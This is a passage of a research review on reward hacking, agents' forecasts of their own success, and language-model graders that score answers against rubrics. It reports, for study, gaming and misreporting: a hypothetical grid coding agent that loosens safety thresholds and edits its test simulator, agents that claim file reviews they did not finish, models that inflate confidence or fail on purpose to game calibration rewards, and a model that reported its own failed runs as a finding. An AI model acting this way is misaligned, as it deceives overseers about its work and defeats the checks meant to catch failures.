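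Ignoring very random policies, or poor ones that a good learning algorithm wouldn't choose, doesn't get around this, because the remaining policies can still vary slightly in every direction. Restricting the robot to a finite list of policies does help. For any such list with policies that behave differently, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, though a designer would still have to find it.

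The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a hackable proxy may do no harm in practice. A robot that fully maximizes the two-room proxy cleans both the attic and the bedroom, which is worth 2 to the owner, more than cleaning the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward even if no optimizer would find them. They advise using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe setting, then checking the policy itself before deploying it.

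### Stopping early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimizing a proxy does harm. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, and gave each a random true reward. They made proxies by mixing that reward with a second random one in different proportions. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as optimization increased. Human designers don't choose proxies at random, so their failure rate could be higher or lower.

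Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall geometrically. Suppose a cleaning robot can vacuum for up to three hours and polish for much longer. The proxy gives one point for each hour of either. The owner values an hour of vacuuming at 2 and an hour of polishing at −1, because polishing wears out the floor. The robot first increases both equally. At three hours of each, the proxy is 6 and the true value is 3. Vacuuming has now reached its limit, so the robot can raise the proxy only by polishing. Three more hours of polishing raise the proxy to 9 and lower the true value to 0.

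The proxy rises more slowly once the robot reaches the limit, and a stopping rule uses this slowdown. The designer treats the proxy's weights and the owner's weights as vectors and estimates θ, the largest angle that might separate them. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of policy change falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. In the example, the proxy's vector is (1, 1) and the owner's is (2, −1). The angle between them is about 72 degrees, so the threshold is 1.34. The gain is 1.41 at first and 1 after vacuuming reaches its limit, so the rule stops training at the best point.

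The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it is pessimistic. It stops as soon as any true reward within the angle would start to fall. If the owner had valued polishing at +1, the robot would have stopped at the same point and missed useful work. On average, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the kind and size of world. The rule also gives no protection if the designer underestimates the angle.

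The rule is therefore most useful where a fall would be much worse than a missed gain. The same rise and fall occurs with learned models of human ratings, and developers often limit optimization there too.

### Staying close to familiar behavior

Laidlaw and colleagues require only that a proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations that a base policy encounters. Average speed meets this requirement because higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. The correlation breaks down when cars stop indefinitely on ramps, which human drivers rarely do. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy does.

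This allows a guarantee that depends on how far the new policy departs from the base policy. If r is the correlation, and both gains are in standard deviations of the rewards under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r.

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies spend their time. It is 0 if they spend it identically, and 1 if the new policy spends all its time in half of the base policy's situations, visiting each twice as often. If r is 0.6, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1.21, the true gain is at least 0.2. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower bound is −1, so the true reward could have fallen by as much as 1.

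This suggests subtracting a penalty based on χ² from the proxy during training. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it compares the actions two policies take in a given situation, not the situations they end up in. The difference matters in tasks with many steps. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes almost the same actions, but it can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

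The following table shows the median true reward of five training runs. Both penalties use χ², at the strength that worked best.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 |
| Proxy alone | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1,290 | −12.29 | −74,800 |
| Proxy, penalty on situations and actions | −1,150 | −11.17 | −47,600 |
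| True reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 |

In the traffic and insulin simulations, the penalty on situations achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. In the epidemic simulation it achieved only 11%, probably because the proxy contains no information about political cost. Staying close to the base policy can prevent a disaster, but it doesn't supply a criterion missing from the proxy.

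These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, and a designer wouldn't have it. The guarantee also requires a known correlation and covers only policies that stay within situations the base policy encounters, so it doesn't apply to an agent that finds a completely new and better way of doing the task.

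### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues go further and train the agent against every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. For any policy, they work out which of these rewards would make it look worst, and then improve the policy against that one. With both gains again in standard deviations, the worst case is

true gain = r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

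With the same numbers as before (r of 0.6 and a proxy gain of 1), the new bound is 0.23 when χ² is 1.21 and −0.79 when χ² is 4. Laidlaw's bounds were 0.2 and −1. The new bound is tighter because it is the exact worst case.

In a second version, the designer knows which criteria matter but not their weights, so the agent prepares for the worst combination of non-negative weights. This also shows the designer which criterion the policy is most likely to neglect.

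Both versions had better worst-case results than Laidlaw's method and remained competitive on the true reward. When Liu and colleagues added criteria that the proxy had left out, the second version lost some of its advantage, while the first still performed well. An agent that prepares for uncertain weights on a fixed list of criteria is still vulnerable if the list is incomplete.

One part of the evaluation favors the trained policies. Liu and colleagues excluded from the average any run in which a policy reached situations the base policy had never encountered, and reported separately how often this happened. They had good reason, since the correlation doesn't limit how bad such situations can be. But the blocked ramp shows that reward hacking is most likely in unfamiliar situations.

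No one has a principled way to choose r, the assumed correlation, when the true reward is unknown. Liu and colleagues tried several values and settled on 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the epidemic and 0.9 for insulin. If a designer sets r too high, the guarantee doesn't hold.

### Would a fixed objective lead to catastrophe?

The simulated failures were harmless, and designers can usually correct a proxy once they notice the problem. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this won't remain true of much more capable systems. Their argument concerns consequentialist objectives, which reward an outcome, such as curing cancer, regardless of how the agent brings it about. Training an agent to copy a doctor's actions is not consequentialist.

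One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its proxy measures the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and changes the simulator so the tests still pass. The proxy improves while the risk of a huge blackout grows. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get a single change accepted.

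Marklund and colleagues compare two baselines. The first is an agent that acts without any information, which they expect to be useless but harmless. The second is a highly capable agent that maximizes a reward unrelated to what people want, which they expect to be disastrous. They call a result catastrophic if its average value is below a threshold somewhere between the two. They then prove a lower bound on the information about people's preferences that a proxy must contain for a fully capable agent to stay above the threshold:

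bits needed ≥ D / p.

D is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, and the other quantity, p, is the highest of these chances. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy must in effect contain a long list of safe alternatives.

The bound depends heavily on D. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the second baseline is 0.001, and p is one in a billion. Then D is about 4 bits, and the bound is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a designer could supply.

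Marklund and colleagues suggest that the real requirement is far larger, because describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of their descriptions. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to pick one out. For D to reach a terabyte, the second baseline would have to be about 2 to the power of −16 trillion. Safe outcomes may be extremely rare, but the coding example doesn't show that they are that rare.

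The main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is false, because someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike a similar one. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value, and argue that p is just as small for a group as for a single outcome. This holds if the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible.

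If they vary independently, the argument is much weaker. Suppose a group has 1,000 equally good outcomes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being possible. The chance that at least one is possible is 63%, so dividing by p multiplies D by about 1.6 instead of 1,000. "The grid works all year" is a broad group of this kind, and a capable agent could probably achieve some version of it in most circumstances.

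The theorem also assumes that the designer sets the proxy before the agent learns about its environment and never changes it. Marklund and colleagues agree that updating the proxy would reduce how much the designer has to specify in advance, much as it helps in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. They leave open when updating would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Updating could fail if the agent acts faster than people can respond or interferes with the updates.

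The agent in the theorem knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy with only a little information can beat the harmless baseline if the agent's optimization is limited enough. They also note that developers often stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters. Such a model doesn't explicitly maximize its training reward, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, though they say in the abstract that the results apply to any objective that modern industrial development produces.

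## Agents that estimate their own chance of success

X's feed predicts what a reader will do with a post, while an AI agent often needs to predict whether its own attempt at a task will work. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by running commands and editing files. It may need the prediction to choose between two ways of repairing a program, or to decide whether to start a job or when to hand it over to a person.

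Suppose a successful repair earns 10 points and every attempt loses 4, whether or not it works. If p is the chance of success, an attempt is worth 10p − 4 on average. An agent that estimates its chance at 77% expects to gain 3.7. If its true chance is 22%, it will lose 1.8 on average and should not attempt the repair, because the break-even chance is 40%.

### Constant and uneven errors

An agent can overestimate every action's chance of success and still choose the best one. Suppose repairs A and B each cost 4 and gain 10 if they work, and A works 60% of the time and B 45%.

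| Repair | True value | Value if both forecasts are 20 points too high | Value if A's forecast is 5 points too high and B's is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The constant error inflates both values equally, so the agent still picks A. The uneven error makes it pick B.

A constant error is harmless only when comparing actions with equal stakes. If success with B were worth 13, B's true value would be 1.85, still below A's. Adding 20 percentage points to both forecasts would raise B's estimated value to 4.45 and A's to 4.0, wrongly ranking B first, because each added point counts for more when success is worth more. A constant error also distorts the choice between acting and doing nothing. If the true chances were 35% and 25%, neither repair would be worth attempting, but adding 20 points would make both seem worthwhile.

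Still, once someone has measured a constant error, they can simply subtract it, whereas correcting an uneven error requires knowing which forecasts are the most inflated.

### Forecasts before, during and after a task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the best coding models at the start of the year. Each worked on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software that average 107 lines across about four files. Another copy of the same model then estimated the chance of success at several points:

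- Before the task, it could read the instructions and the code but couldn't run or change anything.
- During the task, it saw the record of the work so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through.
- After the task, it saw the finished change. In one variant, the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving a number.

They measured discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

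| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean forecast before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean forecast after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

With a gain of 10 and a cost of 4, every mean forecast in the table is high enough to justify an attempt, but the true success rates are all too low. If the agents attempted every task, GPT would lose an average of 0.5 per task, Claude 1.3 and Gemini 1.8.

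All three models ranked the tasks by chance of success slightly more accurately before the work than after it, though they had less information then. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking finished change leads the model to give too little weight to how hard the task was. In one task involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work, on the grounds that nobody was likely to find the setting's exact name without looking it up. Afterwards it estimated 82% because the code looked sound, but the change failed.

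The evidence for this pattern is weak. The 95% interval for GPT's early score is 0.50 to 0.75, and the later score is well inside it. If timing made no difference and the three results were independent, all three would still differ in this direction one time in eight.

Confidence usually fell during the task. Claude's mean forecast of its own success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its true success rate. The drop was slightly larger in attempts that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points), so a rule that stopped an attempt when confidence dropped would have stopped good attempts along with bad ones.

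Reviewers who were told to look for bugs gave lower forecasts, sometimes for good reason. For example, a one-line change that added a field to a book search failed. One reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. Another, told to look for bugs, had given it 25% after noticing that a later step would still leave the field out.

The instruction, though, lowered GPT's forecasts by nearly the same amount on successes (11 points) and failures (12 points), so subtracting a fixed number would have done about as well. It lowered Gemini's by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. A larger drop on failures helps separate good work from bad, but neither model's difference between the two was statistically significant. The bug hunt also cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

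A standard statistical correction calibrated GPT much better than the bug hunt did, reducing the average gap between forecast and success rate to 1 point, compared with 30 for the bug hunt. But GPT's forecasts barely distinguished successes from failures, so most of the corrected ones were probably close to 35% and would not help much in deciding which change to accept.

Asking more models doesn't solve this either. For 87% of the tasks, all three models made the same prediction before the work began about whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those predictions were right.

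### Bad forecasts or bad decisions?

An agent may take on too many tasks because it misjudges its chance of success, or because it ignores an accurate estimate. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tried to distinguish these causes. They offered models a series of nine contracts to write Python functions. Each accepted contract paid $1 if the code was correct and lost the model $1 if it was incorrect. The models could do half of the tasks, so accepting everything and declining everything both earned nothing on average. A perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

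For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it was told whether its code had worked. Its instructions were to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

Every model remained overconfident after this experience. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It had become choosier but no better at telling which tasks it could do. If forecasts rank tasks better than chance, a stricter cutoff is enough to make a profit, for the same reason that subtracting a constant error helps.

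Barkan and colleagues tested whether the models used their forecasts by looking for a cutoff above which each model accepted and below which it declined. The cutoff could vary with the money earned so far. Such cutoffs explained nearly all the decisions. The researchers conclude that the models decide roughly rationally but start from forecasts that are too high.

That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The models wrote the forecast and the decision on one line, so a model may have picked a forecast to fit the decision it was about to make. Barkan and colleagues also worked out how much each model seemed to value money, and found that it always preferred more to less, as a rational agent should. Their equation gives that result for any cutoffs between 0 and 100%, so the test could not have failed. The cutoffs were generally above the break-even point of 50%, which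 they interpret as risk aversion, but a model that had learned to discount its own forecasts would behave the same way.

In another experiment, ten models gave a new forecast after every step of 499 software tasks. Only four were significantly better at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success at the end than at the first step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, so their ranking improved early on and then got worse.

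Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall, not rise, as a task went on. The difference may come from who made the forecast. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy and told it to consider signs of confusion. The tasks and most of the models also differed.

### Small models and newer ones

Larger and newer models did not generally make better forecasts in Barkan's experiments, although successive Claude models seemed to be improving. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) found a clearer gap between one large model, GLM-5.2, and two small ones that can run on a consumer device. Each model read a task to be done by typing commands in a terminal, and estimated its chance of success five times before starting. The study compared the average of these estimates with the results of 32 attempts at each task. The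 forecasts below are the success rates plus the reported overconfidence.

| Model | TBLite: solved | TBLite: forecast | Terminal-Bench 2.1: solved | Terminal-Bench 2.1: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

Here the error differs between models. A system that gave each job to whichever small model was more confident would tend to choose Qwen3.5-9B on both benchmarks, though Tmax-9B is better on both. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B is not always so overconfident, since it forecast 18% on another task that it solved only once.

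Suvarna and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. All three models would have done better by forecasting their own average success rate for every task, which would have scored about 0.20 for GLM-5.2, 0.25 for Tmax-9B and 0.24 for Qwen3.5-9B.

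Agents also implicitly predict success when they declare a task finished. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested web-browsing agents on tasks altered to be harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared at least 99% of their runs complete, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents overestimate the scores they will get on long, specialized tasks, though giving them more information reduced the error.

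Some false reports have little to do with forecasting. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files, and in 68% of runs the agent did not open every file. In four fifths of these incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final report or did not mention the unopened files. It did not need to predict anything, because its own record showed which files it had opened.

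### Rewarding the forecast

Suppose developers train an agent to maximize 10p − 4, where p is the agent's own estimate of its chance of success. The agent can raise the total from −1.8 to 6 by reporting 100% instead of 22%, without getting any better at repairs.

Rewarding a model for its own certainty has a similar weakness. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), directly maximizing certainty improved accuracy at first, but then the model inflated its certainty without performing better, and training collapsed. Using certainty only to compare answers was more stable. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that such rewards eventually fail however they are tuned. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so the model learned to write very short ones. Others averaged uncertainty over the words, and the model padded its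 answers with predictable repetition.

A proper scoring rule avoids this by comparing the forecast with what happened, in such a way that the true probability earns the best score on average. The Brier score is one. If the true chance is p and the agent announces q, its expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

An agent that has a 22% chance of success but announces 77% has an expected penalty of 0.47. Announcing 22% reduces it to 0.17, the lowest possible. Without the squaring, the penalty would be the plain distance between forecast and outcome, and the agent would do best to announce 0%, with an expected penalty of 0.22 compared with 0.34 for the honest answer.

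*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a Brier-type reward from how people use forecasts to make decisions. Someone who breaks even at a 40% chance of success only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 40%. If break-even points are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, averaging the results for all these people gives a reward for correct answers minus the Brier penalty. The forecast is then useful to people with different break-even points.

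### Failing on purpose

An agent that forecasts its own success can avoid any Brier penalty by answering wrongly on purpose and announcing a 0% chance, because the first part of the penalty, p(1 − p), is zero when the agent is certain to fail.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn to game rewards for accurate confidence estimates. A model can get a perfect Brier score by giving a wrong answer with confidence 0. When they trained a small language model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero. Some models trained on rewards with this kind of loophole answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

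The remedy is to add a reward for being correct, but then the weights matter. If a correct answer earns 1 and the Brier penalty has weight k, an honest agent can expect

p − k p(1 − p).

Failing on purpose scores 0. When k is 1, the formula simplifies to p², so trying is always better than failing on purpose, and a better answer always scores higher. When k is 2, it becomes 2p² − p, which is negative for any p below one half. An agent with a 30% chance of success would expect −0.12 from trying, so it would do better to fail on purpose. Tan and colleagues prove that k must be no larger than 1.

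They tested this on questions about several documents, some of which they had removed to make the questions harder.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 1 | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | 53% | 23% | 10% |

The larger weight did the most relative damage on hard questions, as the formula predicts. It also cut accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed it on another. Tan and colleagues do not determine exactly when the problem appears.

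The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has no limit on its penalty for a confident mistake. When correctness and the logarithmic score are weighted equally, giving up has a higher expected total than trying if the chance of success is below about 65%.

Even a well-weighted scoring rule works only if the forecast affects no other part of the reward. Suppose the reward includes G times the forecast, where G is the gain from success, along with a Brier penalty of weight k. If the agent believes its chance of success is p, it maximizes its expected reward by forecasting p + G/(2k), provided that is below 1. With k = 100, it adds 5 percentage points to its forecast for an action with a gain of 10, and 10 points for one with a gain of 20. The agent therefore overstates its chances more for actions with larger gains, even though k is constant. Developers can avoid this by rewarding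 what the action achieved and scoring the forecast separately.

### How far trained confidence carries over

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with weight 1 on both correctness and the Brier score. On questions like those used in training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone. Accuracy was about the same, at 62% and 63% respectively.

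On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any training. So the skill partly carries over, but a gap of 0.21 is still large enough to reverse many decisions. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) found that trained confidence carries over well to new subjects but less well to new kinds of self-judgment, though training on several kinds at once helped somewhat.

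*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) extends the idea from single answers to tasks that take many steps, such as finding and moving objects in a simulated house described in text. The agent makes six attempts at each task. At every step, it writes an action and its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed. When an attempt ends, its outcome becomes the label for all its steps, and each forecast scores 1 minus its squared error. In a failed attempt, a forecast of 80% scores 0.36 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.99. Training then reinforces steps that did better than the average for that task, counting both the forecast's score and whether the attempt succeeded.

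Hathidara compared four versions of this reward on household tasks not seen in training. The average calibration gap fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent's success rate stayed at roughly 20%. Much of the improvement came from the agents learning that success is rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and a constant forecast of 5.7% would have had a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

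Two of the four versions included a small bonus for forecasts near 50%, to keep forecasts from collapsing to 0 or 1. The simpler of the two added this bonus to the ordinary Brier score. Under that rule, the forecast that scores best for a step with a 5.7% chance is about 18%. That agent's average forecast was 16%, so the bonus may explain much of its remaining overconfidence.

The agents learned more than their average success rate. For estimates made in the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, and the most confident tenth of those steps led to success 56% to 66% of the time, up from 49%. The agents got better at predicting which tasks they would fail, but no better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. This may be because when all six attempts at a task fail, the agent learns to lower its confidence from the first step but has no successful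 attempt to compare with the failures. Such an agent could help decide which tasks to hand to a person, but not which attempts to abandon.

Hathidara repeated the training in a text adventure game, where the agent did get better at telling successful attempts from failed ones in the first few steps. A control experiment couldn't establish whether the calibration reward caused the improvement. A third test, on a simulated shopping site, was inconclusive because the agent succeeded less than 2% of the time. The agent trained again in each new setting, so neither result shows whether an agent that has learned to predict its failures in a house could predict them on a shopping site without retraining.

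## Language models that grade answers against a weighted rubric

Developers can check a coding agent's repair by running tests, but they can't check most medical advice or scientific explanations this way. To train a model on these tasks, they often have a second language model, the grader, score each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The score is a weighted sum, and training pushes the first model to raise it.

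### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and as many science questions. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a list of criteria, labeling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers chose the weights for these labels by hand, setting them at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively.

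The grader, GPT-4o-mini, then decides whether an answer meets each criterion. If cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets criterion j and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

Dividing the weighted sum by the total weight gives a perfect answer a score of 1, however many criteria the rubric has. During training, the model writes 16 answers to each question. GRPO, the training method, then makes answers that score above the average of the 16 more likely and the others less likely.

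Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion of weight 5 and nine minor ones of weight 1 each. An answer that fails the essential criterion and meets all the others scores 9/14, or 0.64. An answer that meets the essential criterion and three others scores 8/14, or 0.57. If these were the only two answers in the group, training would make the worse one more likely. Preventing this requires giving the essential criterion a weight above 9 or making it a gate, though a gate can't rank answers that all fail it.

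One of Gunjal's own rubrics has this problem. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly can do harm. Of the rubric's 22 points, 5 are for the formula, 5 for the safe dose and 3 for using the patient's data. An answer that recommended the full 780 could earn 8 points, while one that said only "about 150 over four hours" would earn 5. (Both would also miss a one-point pitfall criterion.)

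Averages over many tasks can hide the same kind of failure. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work done at Epoch AI, a research group. The two best models met 65% of the rubric items on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

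### A sum or one overall mark

A grader can also give one overall score from 1 to 10, with or without seeing the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues compared several of these grading methods. They trained models on 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
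| Overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, grader sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Overall mark, rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Overall mark, rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Overall mark, rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points to the plain overall mark, and the two together added 12. Rubrics written by people did no better than those written by the model, provided the model had a reference answer to work from.

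The paper's best-known results come from the version in which the grader reads the rubric and gives one overall mark. Compared with an overall mark given without a rubric, this version achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The weighted sum also improved on the untrained model, but by less. A grader giving an overall mark can decide that a dangerous dose ruins an otherwise thorough answer, but nobody can check how it combined the criteria, as they could with a weighted sum.

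The weights mattered little, as Dawes's work would suggest. Removing the importance labels gave a score of 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric. Removing the pitfalls did not change the score, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the main HealthBench test, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from learning what that grader scores highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence, because that test has an answer key.

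### How accurate the marks are

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several graders with the majority vote of three stronger models on each criterion.

| Grader | Medicine: agrees | Medicine: wrongly passes | Science: agrees | Science: wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
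| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The weaker graders err mostly by passing criteria they should fail. In science, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 19.8% of the criteria and wrongly failed only 4.4%. Wrong passes are worse for training than wrong failures, because a model can learn to seek out undeserved credit.

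The three stronger models are also an imperfect standard. They scored between 79 and 81 on a measure of agreement with human experts, where 100 is perfect. Experts agree with one another about as well.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer had left unsaid, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The weaker of two training graders made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both.

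*Who Judges Matters* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that graders can favor longer answers and that changing the order of two answers can change which one wins. A grader that marks one answer at a time, as Gunjal's does, avoids the order effect, but a longer answer still has more chances to meet each criterion, even if the grader doesn't favor length itself. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of four models favored longer answers and the fourth, Skywork, did not.

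Wording can affect the grade even more. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that identifies defects and explains its reasons. After a change to its prompt, the system adopted the grader's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate for its explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The share of its defect reports that were correct (its precision) stayed the same.

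### Do graders prefer their own writing?

A model may give its own answers high marks because it is biased or because its answers are better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that the rate at which a grader picks its own answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

One way to measure a grader's bias toward its own answers is to compare its marks with a more trustworthy judgment, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) does. Suppose a grader gives its own answers an average of 8 and a rival's 6, while experts give them 7.5 and 6. Then only half a point of the two-point gap is bias. The comparison must include the rival's marks because a grader that added half a point to everyone's answers would be lenient without favoring its own.

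Graders' apparent preference for their own selections can disappear after controlling for quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated material that models had selected. Kimi K2.6 favored its own selections the most, but nearly every other grader also rated those selections highly. After the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two graders that barely distinguished good work from bad, they found no sign of self-preference. On originality, the graders rated their own selections slightly more harshly.

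*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) instead measures self-preference on questions that the grader itself answered wrongly. A grader may choose its own wrong answer over a right one simply because the question is too hard for it, so the paper also measures how often it chooses a wrong answer by another model of similar ability. If the grader chooses its own wrong answers 40% of the time and the other model's 35%, only the extra 5 points count as self-preference.

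Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better work by Epoch's staff. The models may prefer model-written text in general, rather than their own in particular. Testing this would require each grader to compare its own output with another model's output of similar quality.

Other evidence on the size of self-preference is mixed. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) covers a study of 20 models in which more capable graders were no less biased toward their own work, and sometimes more biased. Garg (*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, 2026) found that graders favored stories from their own model family only slightly. Self-preference is probably real in some graders but smaller than the raw gaps suggest.

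### When the mark rises and the answers get worse

A grader's mistakes matter more when a model is trained on its marks. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both marked the trained model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both marks rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%.

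Constant strictness would lower Claude's marks throughout, so it can't explain why they fell while the other grader's rose. On science questions, Claude's mark fell 22 points from its peak. Late in that training run, every answer ran to the maximum length, and most of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

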